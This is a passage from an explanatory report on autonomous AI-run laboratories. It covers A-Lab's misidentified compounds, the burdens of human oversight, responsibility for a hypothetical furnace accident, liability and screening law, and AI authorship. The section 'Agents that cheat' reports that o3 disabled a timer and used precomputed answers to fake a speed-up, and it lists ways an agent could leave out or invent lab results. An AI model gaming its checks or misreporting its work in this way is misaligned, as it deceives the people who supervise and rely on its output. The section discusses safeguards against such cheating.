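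| Remedy | What it would probably have caught at A-Lab | What it would have missed |
|---|---|---|
| Provenance record | The structures that changed between prediction and fit; the compound in the training data | Disorder, since the log would simply have recorded the wrong conclusion |
| Human review of a sample | The very poor fits | Wrong structures that fit well |
| Preregistration | The changed structures; the unclear meaning of "new" | Poor fits, unless the entry set a standard for them |
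| Repeating the synthesis elsewhere | A fault in A-Lab's own furnaces or robots, if there had been one | Misidentified compounds |
| A search for rival explanations, as in Dara | Many mixtures of known materials | Known compounds missing from the reference databases |

Chemists would have needed the last remedy most, and it depends more on good chemistry than on good record-keeping. Better records would still have shortened the dispute. Leeman and colleagues had to reconstruct the measurements by tracing graphs in the paper's supplement, and they accept that this gave them poorer data than the originals.

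*Rethinking Science in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (Eren and Perez, 2025) proposes independent oversight bodies for autonomous experiments, similar to the committees that review biological safety. These bodies would examine emergency stops, access to data, the risk of misuse and the reliability of the AI's reasoning. They would mainly prevent dangerous experiments, but a committee that tested A-Lab's X-ray software beforehand might also have discovered how it handled disorder.

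Mo acknowledges that smaller laboratories may lack the storage and staff time that detailed records require, and that scientists may explore less freely if they expect others to examine every unfinished idea.

Complete records would also preserve the failed experiments that Bisht and colleagues want models to learn from. About 70% of A-Lab's 353 recipes did not produce their target. In one study that Bisht and colleagues cite, a model trained on unpublished failures chose conditions for making new vanadium compounds more successfully than experienced chemists.

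### The work left to people

Scientific American's *The lab never sleeps. Can the science keep up?* describes a night at A-Lab in 2026. The robots run unattended until a rack jams, a sample spills or an ingredient runs out. The laboratory then stops and sends an email and a Slack message to a graduate student, who can log in from bed, check the cameras and try to fix the problem. Early on, Ceder's team had to attach a fake finger to one machine because the robots had no other way to start it.

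During the day, people improve the machines and decide what the laboratory should investigate. They also do some of the sample handling. In the glovebox version, a person seals each X-ray sample with plastic film before it goes to an instrument outside. Fei and colleagues say they could have automated this step but left it to people for reasons of cost, reliability and flexibility. They put most of the equipment along the glovebox walls, where a person can reach it through the gloves.

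Automated experiments vary widely in how many people they need. GPT-5's protein campaign needed 16 people to prepare and load materials. The Innovative Genomics Institute in California has a system that isolates microbes from cattle guts. It cost about $1 million and runs with one automation engineer and one microbiologist.

Reviewing the results is the hardest job to keep up with. Recursion, a drug-discovery company in Salt Lake City, can run up to 2.2 million experiments a week. At one second each, a person would need about 611 hours to look through one week's work. At that scale, people can choose what the software should flag and examine a sample, but they cannot review every experiment themselves.

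Faster results can also improve the scientists' own work. Ceder says that scientists who wait three months for an answer lose interest in the question, while those who get answers quickly stay engaged and ask different questions. This seems likely for whoever chooses the experiments, but less so for the student who waits for an alarm.

### Why a reliable machine is hard to supervise

The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge explained the student's problem in *Ironies of Automation* (1983), long before it arose in laboratories. Her paper is about people who supervise industrial plants and aircraft. Designers automate the tasks they understand well, so the operator keeps the ones too difficult to automate. The operator must also watch for faults and take over when the machine fails.

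People are bad at both monitoring automated systems and taking over when those systems fail. Even a motivated person cannot watch closely for a rare event for much more than half an hour. Taking over requires skills that fade without practice, and the operator needs them when something unusual has already gone wrong. A more reliable machine makes both problems worse because it gives the operator less practice and less reason to pay attention. Bainbridge concluded that the most successful automation might need the greatest investment in training people.

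With A-Lab's alerts, nobody has to watch a robot all night, but they work only for faults that software can recognise, such as a jammed rack. They don't catch a misread X-ray pattern, because it looks like a successful result.

Some direct evidence that skills fade comes from medicine. In *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025) studied four Polish centres that had begun using AI to help doctors find growths in the bowel. In examinations without AI, doctors found at least one adenoma (a growth that can turn into cancer) in 28.4% of patients before the centres introduced AI and 22.4% afterwards. Something else, such as the mix of patients, may also have changed. The doctors were still doing the examinations themselves, so the result does not show how quickly a chemist would lose skills that a robot had taken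 over completely.

Bainbridge also noticed that the first people to supervise an automated plant had usually learned to run it by hand, and that later generations would not have that experience. *The Industrialization of Research* (Jeannot, 2026) makes a similar argument about science. If an AI does in hours what takes a doctoral student three years, an institution may prefer to buy computers and train fewer students. Output would rise at first, but eventually there would be too few experts to notice when the AI was wrong. Jeannot offers no measurements, so the size of this effect is unknown. A-Lab does show why such experts are needed, since it took experienced solid-state chemists to see the problem with its compounds.

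Bainbridge suggested giving operators regular practice at manual control, or time on a simulator. A materials laboratory could ask students to interpret a random share of the X-ray patterns before they see the software's answer. This would teach the students to read patterns and also provide the human review that Mo recommends for a sample of results.

### Agents that cheat

A supervisor also has to consider whether an agent did the work it reported. Mo describes a 2025 test in which METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, asked OpenAI's o3 model to make a program faster. The model instead found precomputed answers and disabled the timer. METR then asked it ten times whether this was what the user had wanted, and it answered no each time.

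Even a low rate of cheating would add up in unattended work. If an agent cheated in 1% of runs, a campaign of 500 runs would contain about five cases.

METR's test involved only software, so it does not show how often agents would cheat in a wet lab. Physical measurements are harder to game than the score that Co-Scientist raised with longer answers. But an agent could still leave out an inconvenient measurement, change the analysis, or report a repeat it never ran.

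A sensible precaution is to hide the scoring method from the agent. According to Mo, METR found cheating of this kind 43 times more common when agents could see how the scoring worked. A laboratory could also have its instruments save the original data where the agent can read but not change them. A reviewer could then check the agent's report against those data.

### Which questions get studied

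Even honest, accurate experiments could make science worse if everyone ran them on the same topics. Hao and colleagues (2026) examined 41.3 million papers in a *Nature* study. Bisht and colleagues report that scientists who used AI published 3.02 times as many papers as those who did not and received 4.84 times as many citations. But AI adoption was also associated with a 4.63% fall in the range of topics scientists collectively studied and a 22% fall in their engagement with one another.

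A possible explanation is that AI works best where data are plentiful, so it draws scientists towards established fields. Each scientist benefits, but questions with little data get less attention. The comparison between individuals is weaker evidence of AI's effect, because productive scientists may have adopted AI sooner.

The study covers scientific papers in general and does not isolate laboratories where AI ran the experiments. Automated experiments might even widen the range of topics, because they can produce data where little exists. A-Lab's glovebox agents tried 72% of the 171 possible pairs among 19 metals, which is broad coverage for one campaign.

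That breadth was all within one question, though. Bisht and colleagues use battery materials of this kind to show how an easily measured goal can crowd out others. A useful battery material must conduct ions well, remain stable where it touches the electrodes, and be practical to manufacture. A-Lab's campaign measured conductivity and purity. Its agents could search hundreds of compositions for those two properties without showing whether any would work in a battery.

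## Who is responsible when an AI-run experiment goes wrong

Errors in identifying A-Lab's crystals led to a journal correction. An experiment that starts without anyone's approval can also break equipment or injure someone, as in the hypothetical accident below.

A university scientist uses an agent to search for new ceramics. The agent sends its experiments to a commercial cloud laboratory, where robots mix powders and heat them in a furnace. The scientist has approved the ingredients and the budget, but not the individual runs. The furnace's driver software rejects temperatures above 1,100°C and heating rates above 10 degrees a minute. The agent orders a run at 900°C in a sealed tube, with an ingredient that gives off gas when hot. Every setting is within its limit, but no limit covers gas in a sealed tube. At 3 a.m. the tube bursts and damages the furnace, and hot fragments burn a technician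 who has come to check an alarm.

Asking who is responsible could then mean any of four things:

- **Cause:** What made the tube burst? The agent's order did, but so did the missing limit and the gas.
- **Blame:** Did anyone do something wrong?
- **Compensation:** Who pays for the furnace and the technician's injury?
- **Explanation:** Who has to tell the technician why this happened?

*Unravelling Responsibility for AI* (2023) draws similar lines between causal, moral and legal responsibility, and adds the responsibility that comes with a role, such as a safety engineer's. It treats causing an outcome as necessary but not sufficient for blame or liability; the gas, for example, helped cause the accident but is not to blame for it.

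Different parties may have caused the failure, have to pay for it or have to explain it. An insurer may pay for a damaged furnace without having caused anything, and a scientist may have to explain the agent's instructions even if she did nothing wrong. The agent may have caused the failure, but it is a poor candidate for the other kinds of responsibility. As King points out, an AI system cannot lose its job or its licence, go to prison or compensate anyone. *Towards Scientific Intelligence* (2025), a survey of scientific agents, likewise holds that final moral responsibility must stay with humans, but this principle does not settle which humans are responsible.

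### The responsibility gap

Matthias (2004), in *The responsibility gap*, argued that sometimes no human is responsible. He started from the ordinary rule for machines, which is that whoever had control is responsible. If you burn down your house with a candle, you are responsible, because everyone knows how candles behave, but if the candle explodes, the manufacturer is responsible. The instructions for use mark the point where control passes from the maker to the user.

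Learning machines do not fit this rule. One of his examples is a Mars rover that records what each stretch of ground looked like and how hard it was to cross, then uses those records to choose its route. If it drives into a hole, the operator on Earth did not steer it there. The programmer can reply that the method was sound and that the rover acted on what it had learned on Mars. In another example, a lift that adapts to the traffic in an office tower leaves an executive stranded on the 34th floor for half an hour, and the missed meeting costs a lot of money. The manufacturer might be able to prove that the lift will eventually settle on good behaviour, but could not have predicted what it would do that morning. A machine that learns by trial and error has to make some errors, however well it is programmed.

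The argument has two premises and a conclusion:

1. A person is responsible for what a machine does only if that person has enough control over it and knows the relevant facts.
2. Nobody has enough control over a learning machine, or can foresee what it will do.
3. Therefore nobody is responsible for what it does.

Matthias thought it unrealistic to stop using such machines, and he wanted moral and legal ways to deal with the gap.

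The first premise is too strong if it means that a person must foresee the particular accident. Nyholm (2017), in *Attributing Agency to Automated Systems*, gives the example of someone using equipment that they know is dangerous and that runs on a randomising algorithm. The user can neither predict nor control what it will do, but is responsible for the harm because they chose to switch it on. It is therefore enough to foresee the kind of harm. The scientist needed to realise that an agent free to choose ingredients, containers and temperatures might combine them dangerously, even if she could not predict that this tube would burst on this night.

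The second premise is often true of a machine's individual choices, but people still control the conditions under which it makes them. Somebody decided what the agent could order, which limits the driver would enforce and whether the furnace could run unattended. Matthias argued that human supervision becomes impossible when a machine is too fast or knows more than its operator. Some laboratory work is like that, including GPT-5's protein campaign. But when a furnace run takes all night, a chemist has time to read one order beforehand. If nobody read it, that was a decision about staffing and speed, and the people who made that decision can answer for it.

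The conclusion is also narrower than it seems, because somebody may be responsible for putting the machine in a position to choose even if nobody is responsible for its choice. Matthias allows in a footnote that the lift's manufacturer might be at fault for selling it without a proper warning. He calls this a different point, but it could be the main one for an injured technician.

In the remaining cases, no one could reasonably have foreseen or prevented the harm. Such cases existed before machines could learn. Matthias describes an ordinary remote-controlled rover that falls into a hole because of a sandstorm and a 20-minute signal delay. He says that nobody is responsible for the loss, and that society shares the cost of such accidents through taxes and insurance. Learning machines may make these blameless accidents more common.

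### Whoever starts the machine

Calderonio (2025), in *The Start Button Problem*, tries to find the missing control in the act of starting the system. He imagines a fully automated car factory that runs only after a person presses a button. One day a part is missing, and instead of stopping, the robots redesign the car to do without it. Nobody ordered this, but Calderonio argues that the robots did not decide it either, because they were carrying out a program that allowed them to adapt. In his view, the person's control is concentrated in pressing the button, and the person also has foresight, because anyone who starts an autonomous system knows that it may make mistakes. He therefore thinks we can blame a commander who activates an autonomous weapon that kills the wrong person.

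One objection is that outside events trigger human actions too. Calderonio replies that a person whose alarm clock rings can stay in bed, while the factory cannot refuse to start. If a programmer added a rule that made it refuse at random, the refusal would express the programmer's will. He gives a similar answer to the suggestion that the user has delegated the job. When one person delegates a task to another, some responsibility moves with it because the other person can accept or decline. A program can do neither, so the responsibility stays with the user.

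This argument works against anyone who hopes to escape blame by saying that the agent decided. But it wrongly treats knowing that a system will sometimes go wrong as the same as having reason to expect a particular failure, such as a burst tube. Every driver knows that brakes can fail, yet we do not blame the driver of a well-maintained car when that happens.

An experiment may also have several start buttons. The scientist might have launched the agent in March, a scheduling program might have started the furnace, and the technician might have switched on the robots that afternoon. King thinks it is too simple to hold the scientist who presses the final button responsible for everything that happens next. Calderonio says only that his argument may narrow the gap, perhaps without closing it.

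### Human direction

Nyholm bases responsibility on a continuing relationship rather than a single act. He imagines an adult and a child robbing a bank. The child holds the gun and does most of the work, but the adult had the idea, supervises and would step in if necessary, so we hold the adult responsible. In Nyholm's view, automated cars and military robots are like the child. They pursue goals and follow rules, but people set those goals and can stop or change the machines.

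More than one person may be in the adult's position, as two crashes in 2016 showed. Google accepted some of the responsibility when one of its self-driving cars hit a bus. After a Tesla on autopilot hit a truck, killing the Tesla's driver, the company said the customer was always in control and responsible. Nyholm suggests asking who was supervising the machine, who could have stopped it, whose preferences it followed, who was best placed to watch it and who understood roughly how it worked. Ownership and professional roles also count.

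In the furnace case, these questions have more than one answer. The scientist set the goal, the cloud laboratory could stop the run, and the model's developer shaped how the agent plans. The problem seems to be that several parties are each partly responsible, not that nobody is.

Even if an AI agent is only an instrument, the people who use it are responsible for using it carefully, so it matters little here whether a machine can collaborate with anyone. Some philosophers doubt that it can, since it may have no intentions to share. A more serious limit, which Nyholm accepts, is that his view applies only while people can control, update or at least stop the machine. If they lost that ability, there could be real gaps in responsibility.

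### Whether a gap would matter

In *There Is No Techno-Responsibility Gap*, Tigard (2020) denies that technology creates a responsibility gap. He sees moral responsibility as a flexible set of practices that can extend to new kinds of machine. This is plausible if responsibility includes more than blame. After an accident that was nobody's fault, the cloud laboratory can still explain what happened, compensate the technician and change its rules. But if the technician wants to know who did wrong, even flexible practices cannot identify someone to blame.

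Others accept that there may be gaps and question whether they are bad. *Moral Responsibility and Autonomous Technologies*, a chapter from Cambridge University Press, argues that autonomous systems need not create a gap and that one would not necessarily be a problem. Danaher, in *Tragic Choices and the Virtue of Techno-Responsibility Gaps*, goes further and welcomes some gaps, because people sometimes face choices in which every option wrongs someone, and a machine could relieve them of that burden. His argument hardly applies to the furnace, where no one faced a tragic choice and reading the order would have taken a few minutes.

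The strongest argument for a real gap in responsibility concerns agents without owners. Leibo, Vezhnevets and colleagues (2025), in *A Pragmatic View of AI Personhood*, imagine an agent that earns enough to pay for its own servers and keeps running for years after its owner dies. If it then causes harm, there is no one to sue. Even a living owner might avoid liability by arguing that they neither controlled nor foresaw the agent's decision.

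Some proposed remedies draw on older law. A court can seize a ship to pay for the damage it caused, even if the court cannot reach the owner. Roman slaveholders could give a slave a separate fund for doing business, which limited the slaveholder's liability to the value of the fund. An AI agent could similarly be required to carry insurance or keep money in escrow, where a third party holds it to cover any damage.

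Laboratories are among the less likely places for this kind of gap, because furnaces and robots have owners. But an AI agent with no owner could order experiments from a cloud laboratory. The laboratory can guard against this by accepting orders only if an identifiable person or institution takes responsibility for them, and a deposit would help pay for broken equipment.

### The person nearest the accident

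People can also blame the wrong person. In *Moral Crumple Zones*, Elish (2019) studied accidents including the 1979 partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant, and found that responsibility could fall on a human operator who had little control over what the system did. The front of a car crumples in a crash to protect the driver, whereas a moral crumple zone protects the technology at the expense of the nearest operator, according to EPIC, an organisation for ethnographers.

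The technician could easily become a crumple zone, taking the blame for a failure that was largely outside their control. Suppose laboratory rules require staff to wait 30 minutes after an alarm before going near a furnace, and the technician waited ten. An incident report could call this human error, and that would be partly right. But the technician did not choose the reaction, and could not have known that the tube contained gas or stopped it from bursting. Calling the accident human error would also let everyone else leave the software and the limits unchanged.

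Approval points can create crumple zones too. If a laboratory asks a student to approve 200 orders a night and one proves dangerous, the record will show that the student approved it. *Meaningful human control* (2021) offers a useful rule that people should not have more responsibility than authority, or more authority than ability. The student has the authority to reject an order but lacks the ability to judge it at that rate. King similarly warns that a nominal approver creates only an illusion of accountability, and says a real approver needs enough information, time, authority and competence.

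### King's four tests

Instead of looking for one responsible person, King starts from the whole chain of people and organisations behind an experiment. It runs from the developers of the model and the suppliers of its data to laboratory operators, funders and regulators. He proposes that responsibility should follow four things:

1. control over the relevant action
2. knowledge of the risk, or a reasonable chance of foreseeing it
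3. the ability to prevent or reduce the harm
4. the formal duties of the person or organisation

The first two resemble Matthias's conditions, but King asks them of every party and not only of the operator and manufacturer. The last two catch people who did nothing when they should have acted. This is how the tests might apply to the furnace:

| Party | Control | Foresight | Power to prevent | Formal duty |
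|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model developer | None over this run | Knows that the model sometimes plans badly | Could warn users or improve the model's safety checks | To customers, under contract and product law |
| Driver author | Chose the limits that the software enforces | Good, if told that the laboratory uses sealed tubes | Could have blocked sealed tubes or lowered their temperature limit | To meet the agreed specification |
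| Cloud laboratory | Accepted the order and ran the furnace | Good, since it knows its furnaces and containers | Could have fitted a shield and kept staff away | To protect its employees |
| Lead scientist | Chose the goal, the ingredients and the agent's freedom | Good, if chemists know that the ingredient gives off gas | Could have excluded the combination or asked to approve it | To assess the hazards of her experiments |
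| University | Allowed the agent to order work without approval | General | Could have required a safety review | To supervise its research |

On these facts, the cloud laboratory is the most responsible for the injury. It knew the equipment, employed the technician and could have protected her regardless of what was in the tube. The scientist shares responsibility for the reaction because she knew the chemistry and let the agent combine the ingredients freely. The driver author's responsibility depends on the specification. If it mentioned only open crucibles, the author had little reason to think about gas pressure.

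Small changes to the story alter the result:

- The agent's order described the sealed tube as open. The cloud laboratory then had less chance to foresee the burst, and more of the responsibility moves to the scientist and the university.
- The developer knew that its model often left out the type of container, and told nobody. It now has a large share.
- An intruder raised the temperature after the agent had placed the order. King warns that attackers could damage equipment in this way. The intruder is to blame, along with anyone who neglected the security of the system.
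- No chemist could have known that the mixture would give off gas. Nobody is to blame for choosing it, but the cloud laboratory may still be at fault for having no shield.

The last version is closest to Matthias's gap. If the accident happened even though the laboratory had a good shield and sensible rules, no one would be to blame, but the technician would still need compensation and an explanation.

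King's tests are better at identifying the responsible parties than at dividing responsibility among them. They do not establish whether a party with a clear duty and little control is more responsible than one with an unclear duty and a lot of control. A court or an insurer would still have to decide how much each party pays.

### Deciding beforehand

King therefore wants institutions to settle the duties before an accident. Each autonomous system would have a responsibility map that answers a fixed set of questions. For the furnace it might look like this:

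| Question | Possible answer |
|---|---|
| Who may authorise each class of experiment? | The agent for open crucibles; a named chemist for sealed tubes |
| Who monitors the runs? | The cloud laboratory's night supervisor |
| Who can suspend the system? | The night supervisor and the lead scientist |
| Who verifies the conclusions? | The lead scientist |
| Who investigates failures? | The safety officers of the cloud laboratory and the university |
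| Who reports incidents? | The cloud laboratory |
| Who is legally and ethically accountable? | The cloud laboratory for the workplace; the university for the choice of experiments |

The first row would have prevented the accident by sending the order to a chemist, but only if someone had thought of sealed tubes when drawing up the map. The people who forgot them when setting the driver's limits might have forgotten them again. The map is more dependable for assigning the work that follows an accident. It also lets people object beforehand to duties they have no means of carrying out.

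*What's my role?* (2024) presented a method for diagramming who is responsible for what while engineers are still designing a system, partly to prevent unfair blame later. One of its examples is the safety driver of an automated car, who must intervene after a warning. *Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI* (2026) gives a philosophical reason for doing this early, arguing that responsibility after an event depends on the obligations people had before it. If nobody had a duty to check for gas, it is hard to say afterwards who failed to check. A missing duty can create a responsibility gap, which an institution can fill by assigning the duty.

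A map also needs supporting evidence. King asks for tamper-resistant logs that would let investigators reconstruct an accident. Without a provenance record, the university could not show whether the agent chose the sealed tube or the cloud laboratory's software substituted one.

### How far existing practice carries over

Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues at Google DeepMind (2026) see less need for new principles. In *Agentic Economies for Autonomous Scientific Discovery*, they argue that most liability questions fit current practice, because AI scientists would work inside established institutions. Science already involves large teams from several organisations. Employers are liable for their workers' negligence, and manufacturers for defective products. Contracts between agents could include terms for damaged equipment, and reviewers could use the records to decide whether a failure came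 from the design of an experiment or from its execution.

A contract works well for the furnace, because the university and the cloud laboratory can agree in advance that whoever designs a faulty experiment pays for the repair. It works less well for the technician, who did not sign it. The rule that makes employers pay when an employee is careless also needs adjustment, because an agent is not an employee. A court would have to find a careless person behind the agent's order or extend the rule to cover software.

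Tomašev and colleagues exclude research on human subjects, reasoning that human experts would always lead it. That assumption is already doubtful, because Wehr and colleagues' AI agents have run psychology experiments on people.

The two proposals agree on the main practical points. Both call for a clear record of who did what, and both raise concerns about the people who have to check it. Tomašev and colleagues expect that faster research will need more human experts, who may come to trust the machines too readily. Their proposal would let software settle minor cases. King's proposal adds a requirement that an institution name the responsible people before the system runs. Under existing law, someone can usually be made to pay after an accident, but the law is less effective at ensuring that a particular chemist reads the order beforehand.

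### Safety duties and compensation

Under workplace safety law, an employer's duties mostly do not depend on whether a person or an AI chose the experiment. In the United States, the Occupational Safety and Health Act of 1970 requires employers to keep workplaces free of recognised hazards likely to cause death or serious injury. A separate federal standard requires laboratories that use hazardous chemicals to have a written plan for protecting their staff. Britain's Health and Safety at Work Act of 1974 requires employers to protect their workers, and others affected by the work, as far as is reasonably practicable. A 1989 European directive makes employers responsible for safety in every aspect of the work, even if they hire outside experts to help.

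The cloud laboratory therefore cannot defend itself merely by saying that a customer's agent designed the reaction. Regulators would ask whether the laboratory had assessed the risk of heating sealed tubes and trained its staff to respond to alarms. If the technician was admitted to hospital for treatment, a US employer would normally have to report the admission within 24 hours.

An injured technician can be compensated before anyone settles who was to blame. Most American employers carry workers' compensation insurance, which pays for workplace injuries without proof of fault. In return, the technician usually cannot sue her employer, but she can still sue other companies, such as the maker of the furnace or the driver. This addresses much of the practical problem behind the responsibility gap, since she gets some money even if nobody did wrong.

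The European Union's revised Product Liability Directive applies to products that reach the market after 9 December 2026, and it counts software, including AI, as a product. An injured person has to show that the product was defective and caused the harm, but not that the manufacturer was careless. The directive covers the technician's burns but not property used only for work, so the cloud laboratory would have to recover the cost of the furnace through its contract or insurance.

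### Screening orders

A cloud laboratory also has to consider customers who want to cause harm. Customer screening checks who is placing an order, and sequence screening compares any DNA ordered with that of known pathogens and toxins. Neither would have stopped the furnace accident, because the scientist was a legitimate customer and her order contained no DNA.

Tomašev and colleagues say that two US measures have mandated strict screening of DNA synthesis. The first, President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI, used federal research funding to encourage screening. President Trump revoked it in January 2025, and in May 2025 he ordered officials to revise or replace the screening framework that had followed from it. The second, the Biosecurity Modernization and Innovation Act, was introduced in the Senate in 2026 and creates no duties until Congress enacts it. Many DNA suppliers screen their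 orders voluntarily under an industry agreement. Rules about selling DNA would not apply to a cloud laboratory that only mixes chemicals or heats powders, so the checks there depend largely on the laboratory's own policy.

Matching sequences also has a technical weakness, because an AI could design a harmful protein that resembles nothing on the list. Tomašev and colleagues propose that a separate AI predict what each ordered sequence would do and pass dangerous ones to a human reviewer. They acknowledge that someone could adjust a sequence until the screening AI missed the danger, or avoid the cloud laboratory by using a desktop DNA printer. They suggest that the printers' hardware should work only with a signed permit for each job.

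King would add safeguards at other points, including limits on what an agent can buy and physical interlocks, which stop a machine regardless of the software's instructions. High-risk experiments would need a person's authorisation. He proposes several layers because each will sometimes fail. Having several layers also makes responsibility easier to trace, provided each has an owner.

### The European research exemption

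The EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, does not apply to AI systems or models developed and put into service solely for scientific research and development. A university that builds an agent only to run its own materials experiments could probably use this exemption, but a general-purpose model such as GPT-5 or Claude would not qualify, because its developer also sells it for other purposes. According to the Act's preamble, other AI systems remain subject to the rules even when researchers use them.

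A laboratory agent often consists of a commercial model inside software that the university wrote for a single project. The model's developer would keep its duties as provider, while the university might argue that its own system is exempt. The university could lose that argument if it later sold the system to a manufacturer to run a production line.

The exemption is also only from the AI Act, so a European cloud laboratory would owe its technician the same protection whether or not the agent that ordered the reaction was exempt.

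## Authorship and inventorship for work done by AI

If the agent in the furnace example had made a valuable new ceramic instead of bursting a tube, people would ask who deserved the credit. Most journals would not let them name the agent as an author, and most patent offices would not let them name it as the inventor. The two rules have different reasons behind them, so a discovery could have many human authors and no legal inventor.

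### What an author's name is for

An author's name on a scientific paper gives credit, which affects who gets hired, promoted and funded. It also shows who is accountable for the work. When chemists doubted A-Lab's compounds, they knew whom to challenge, and the researchers named on the paper published the correction.

The International Committee of Medical Journal Editors (ICMJE), whose recommendations many medical journals follow, ties credit to accountability. Under ICMJE's *Defining the Role of Authors and Contributors*, an author must meet four criteria:

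1. contribute substantially to the design of the work, or to collecting, analysing or interpreting the data
2. draft the paper or review it critically
3. approve the final version
4. agree to be accountable for all aspects of the work, so that someone investigates any doubt about its accuracy or integrity

Anyone who meets all four criteria should be an author. Contributors who meet fewer belong in the acknowledgements. Raising the money or supervising the group is not enough by itself to qualify for authorship.

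ICMJE bars chatbots from authorship because they cannot be responsible for a paper's accuracy, integrity and originality. The Committee on Publication Ethics (COPE), which advises journals, took the same position in February 2023. COPE (2023) added the legal reason that an AI tool cannot declare a conflict of interest or manage copyright. The American Mathematical Society adopted COPE's statement in *Use of Artificial Intelligence*, and the journal *Science* also bars AI authors. Springer's rule, reproduced in *Top 100 Publishers’ Author Guidelines on Generative Artificial Intelligence*, is that language models "do not currently satisfy" its authorship criteria, which leaves room for the rule to change.

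In January 2026, ICMJE expanded its guidance with a separate section, *Use of Artificial Intelligence in Publishing*, but it still tells authors not to list AI as an author or cite it as one (ICMJE, 2026). Authors must disclose which tool they used and why, in the acknowledgements for help with writing and in the methods section for help with collecting or analysing data. An agent that chose the experiments would therefore be described in the methods section, as instruments are.

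### Whether an author must be able to answer

The argument behind these rules is short:

1. An author must be able to answer for the work.
2. An AI cannot answer for the work.
3. Therefore an AI cannot be an author.

The second premise seems right for present systems. Answering for a mistake requires having something to lose, which a model does not, and still being there to correct the record years later, when the developer may have withdrawn the model. The premise would be false if answering only meant explaining, since a model may explain a step in its proof more patiently than a human colleague would.

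The first premise is weaker, because journals already make exceptions to it. The Association for Computing Machinery (ACM), a major computer science publisher, requires every author to be an identifiable human who takes full responsibility for the content. Yet its policy, quoted in Silicon Reckoner's *Quick clarification on authorship*, allows authors who die before publication to stay on the byline if their estate agrees. A reader who commented on that article argues that the ACM could add AI co-authors just as safely, because each human author already answers for the whole paper, including the AI's part.

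Defenders of the ban on AI authorship can reply that a dead author, unlike an AI, was accountable while doing the work and could have refused to sign. That difference is real, but it shows only that an AI should never be the sole author. A journal needs someone to answer for every part of a paper, but it doesn't need every author to do so.

The main objection to the bar is that it can leave the source of an idea unrecorded. *Authorship in the AI Age* (2026), a post on the theoretical computer science blog Computational Complexity, gives an example. You write a paper with a student by email, and you both seem to contribute equally. Then you learn that the student was mostly pasting your emails into ChatGPT and sending back its replies. The post concludes that the student should be removed as an author, but that it would feel strange to publish the paper as your work alone.

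Disclosing the use of AI solves part of the problem. But "we used ChatGPT" could describe anything from correcting the spelling to supplying the central idea, and a researcher who is not allowed to list the model as an author has no obvious way to credit it for a particular step.

### Bylines that name a machine or a company

Some researchers have deliberately ignored the ban on AI authorship. In October 2025, James Zou of Stanford University and colleagues held Agents4Science, an online conference for papers with an AI system as the main contributor and first author. Humans could be co-authors. AI systems did the first round of reviewing, and human experts then judged the leading papers. The conference accepted 48 of more than 300 submissions. Because it was an experiment in what AI can do as an author and reviewer, its acceptance rate doesn't indicate how such papers would fare at an ordinary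 journal.

OpenAI credits some of its mathematics to the company rather than to individuals. In May 2026 its model disproved a conjecture by Paul Erdős about how many pairs of points on a plane can be the same distance apart, and the paper's only listed author was "OpenAI". Sébastien Bubeck of OpenAI told the bloggers at Computational Complexity that the whole company had achieved the result, so they should not single out the people who had prompted the model and checked its proof. The bloggers accept this for the Erdős paper and compare it with the paper that verified the Higgs boson, which had only "ATLAS Collaboration" on its author line but named nearly 3,000 people at the end. They think OpenAI should do the same if it publishes, and name someone to handle the legal questions. ICMJE likewise allows a group name only if the paper identifies the members who take responsibility, and the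 ACM does not allow collective authorship.

OpenAI's *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science* also argues that if people signed a proof that came wholly from an AI, readers would get a false picture of what the AI had done and of people's own intellectual work. Staff helped prepare the manuscripts, and the company takes responsibility for the proofs being correct. Crediting the company is more honest about where the ideas came from than listing employees would be, but it is less useful to a reader with a question, because a company's name does not identify anyone who understands the proof. The policy now covers a lot of work. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI maths release*, reports that OpenAI published 722 papers written by a model it had not released.

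Anthropic has gone further and listed its model as an author. A reader of the Computational Complexity post pointed out that Anthropic had announced its own disproof of the Erdős conjecture with "Claude" as an author. In August, Anthropic's *Learning more about Claude's mathematical capabilities* (2026) described another result as "Claude's paper", and Scientific American's *No, Anthropic’s AI didn’t just solve math’s hardest problem* also called Claude the paper's writer. The paper concerns the Riemann hypothesis, the conjecture that certain zeros of a function connected with prime numbers all lie on one line. Mathematicians had proved this for at least 41.6% of the zeros, and Claude raised the figure to 67.2%.

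That result has no obvious human author. Jarred Sumner, a staff member who is not a mathematician, asked Claude to attempt the hypothesis and then mostly sent encouragement such as "keep going". Claude ran about 60 copies of itself, which developed the ideas, checked them and wrote the paper. Two of Anthropic's mathematicians then validated the proof.

Under ICMJE's authorship criteria, which were written for medicine, Claude would meet the first two, substantial contribution and drafting or revising the paper, but fail the fourth, accountability. The staff could accept accountability, but it is doubtful whether asking for a proof or checking a finished one counts as a substantial contribution. Read strictly, the criteria might leave the paper with no author.

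Middleton, Shaw and Gauntlett report in *What does generative AI mean for science?* that in February 2026 four physicists added Kevin Weil, a manager at OpenAI, to their preprint as an author "on behalf of" ChatGPT 5.2, which they had used extensively. This compromise gives readers a person to contact, but it formally credits him for what the model did.

Papers about physical experiments have been more conventional about authorship. The GPT-5 protein preprint by Smith and colleagues lists 52 human authors, 46 from Ginkgo and six from OpenAI. OpenAI therefore treats its model differently in the laboratory, which is reasonable given how much of that project people did. King calls Adam the first machine to discover new scientific knowledge autonomously, but the 2009 paper on Adam also lists only human authors.

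### The Leiden Declaration

Many mathematicians want to reserve credit for people. After a conference in the Netherlands, a working group of 16 wrote the *Leiden Declaration on Artificial Intelligence and Mathematics*, published on 2 June 2026. It holds that credit and responsibility belong to humans and should not be given to automated systems. It also asks mathematicians to disclose the tools they use, to look for the earlier work that made an AI's result possible, and to admit when they cannot trace that work. The International Mathematical Union endorsed the declaration, and more than 2,600 people have signed it.

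COPE's reasons concern what an AI cannot do, and the declaration adds that AI may hide the human labour behind a result. Claude's paper supports this point, since it drew heavily on a series of papers by four mathematicians and on a 2000 paper by Enrico Bombieri. But scientists normally cite the people whose work they build on rather than make them co-authors, so hidden labour is a better argument for careful citation than for a human byline.

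Timothy Gowers, a Fields Medalist, gave the declaration's position on authorship as a reason for not signing. He imagines an AI that reads the literature and solves many of the problems it finds, and he thinks such a system should be able to count as an author. Michael Harris, who helped write the declaration, quotes Gowers in his newsletter, Silicon Reckoner, and replies that the position is political and was never meant to follow from a universal concept of the author.

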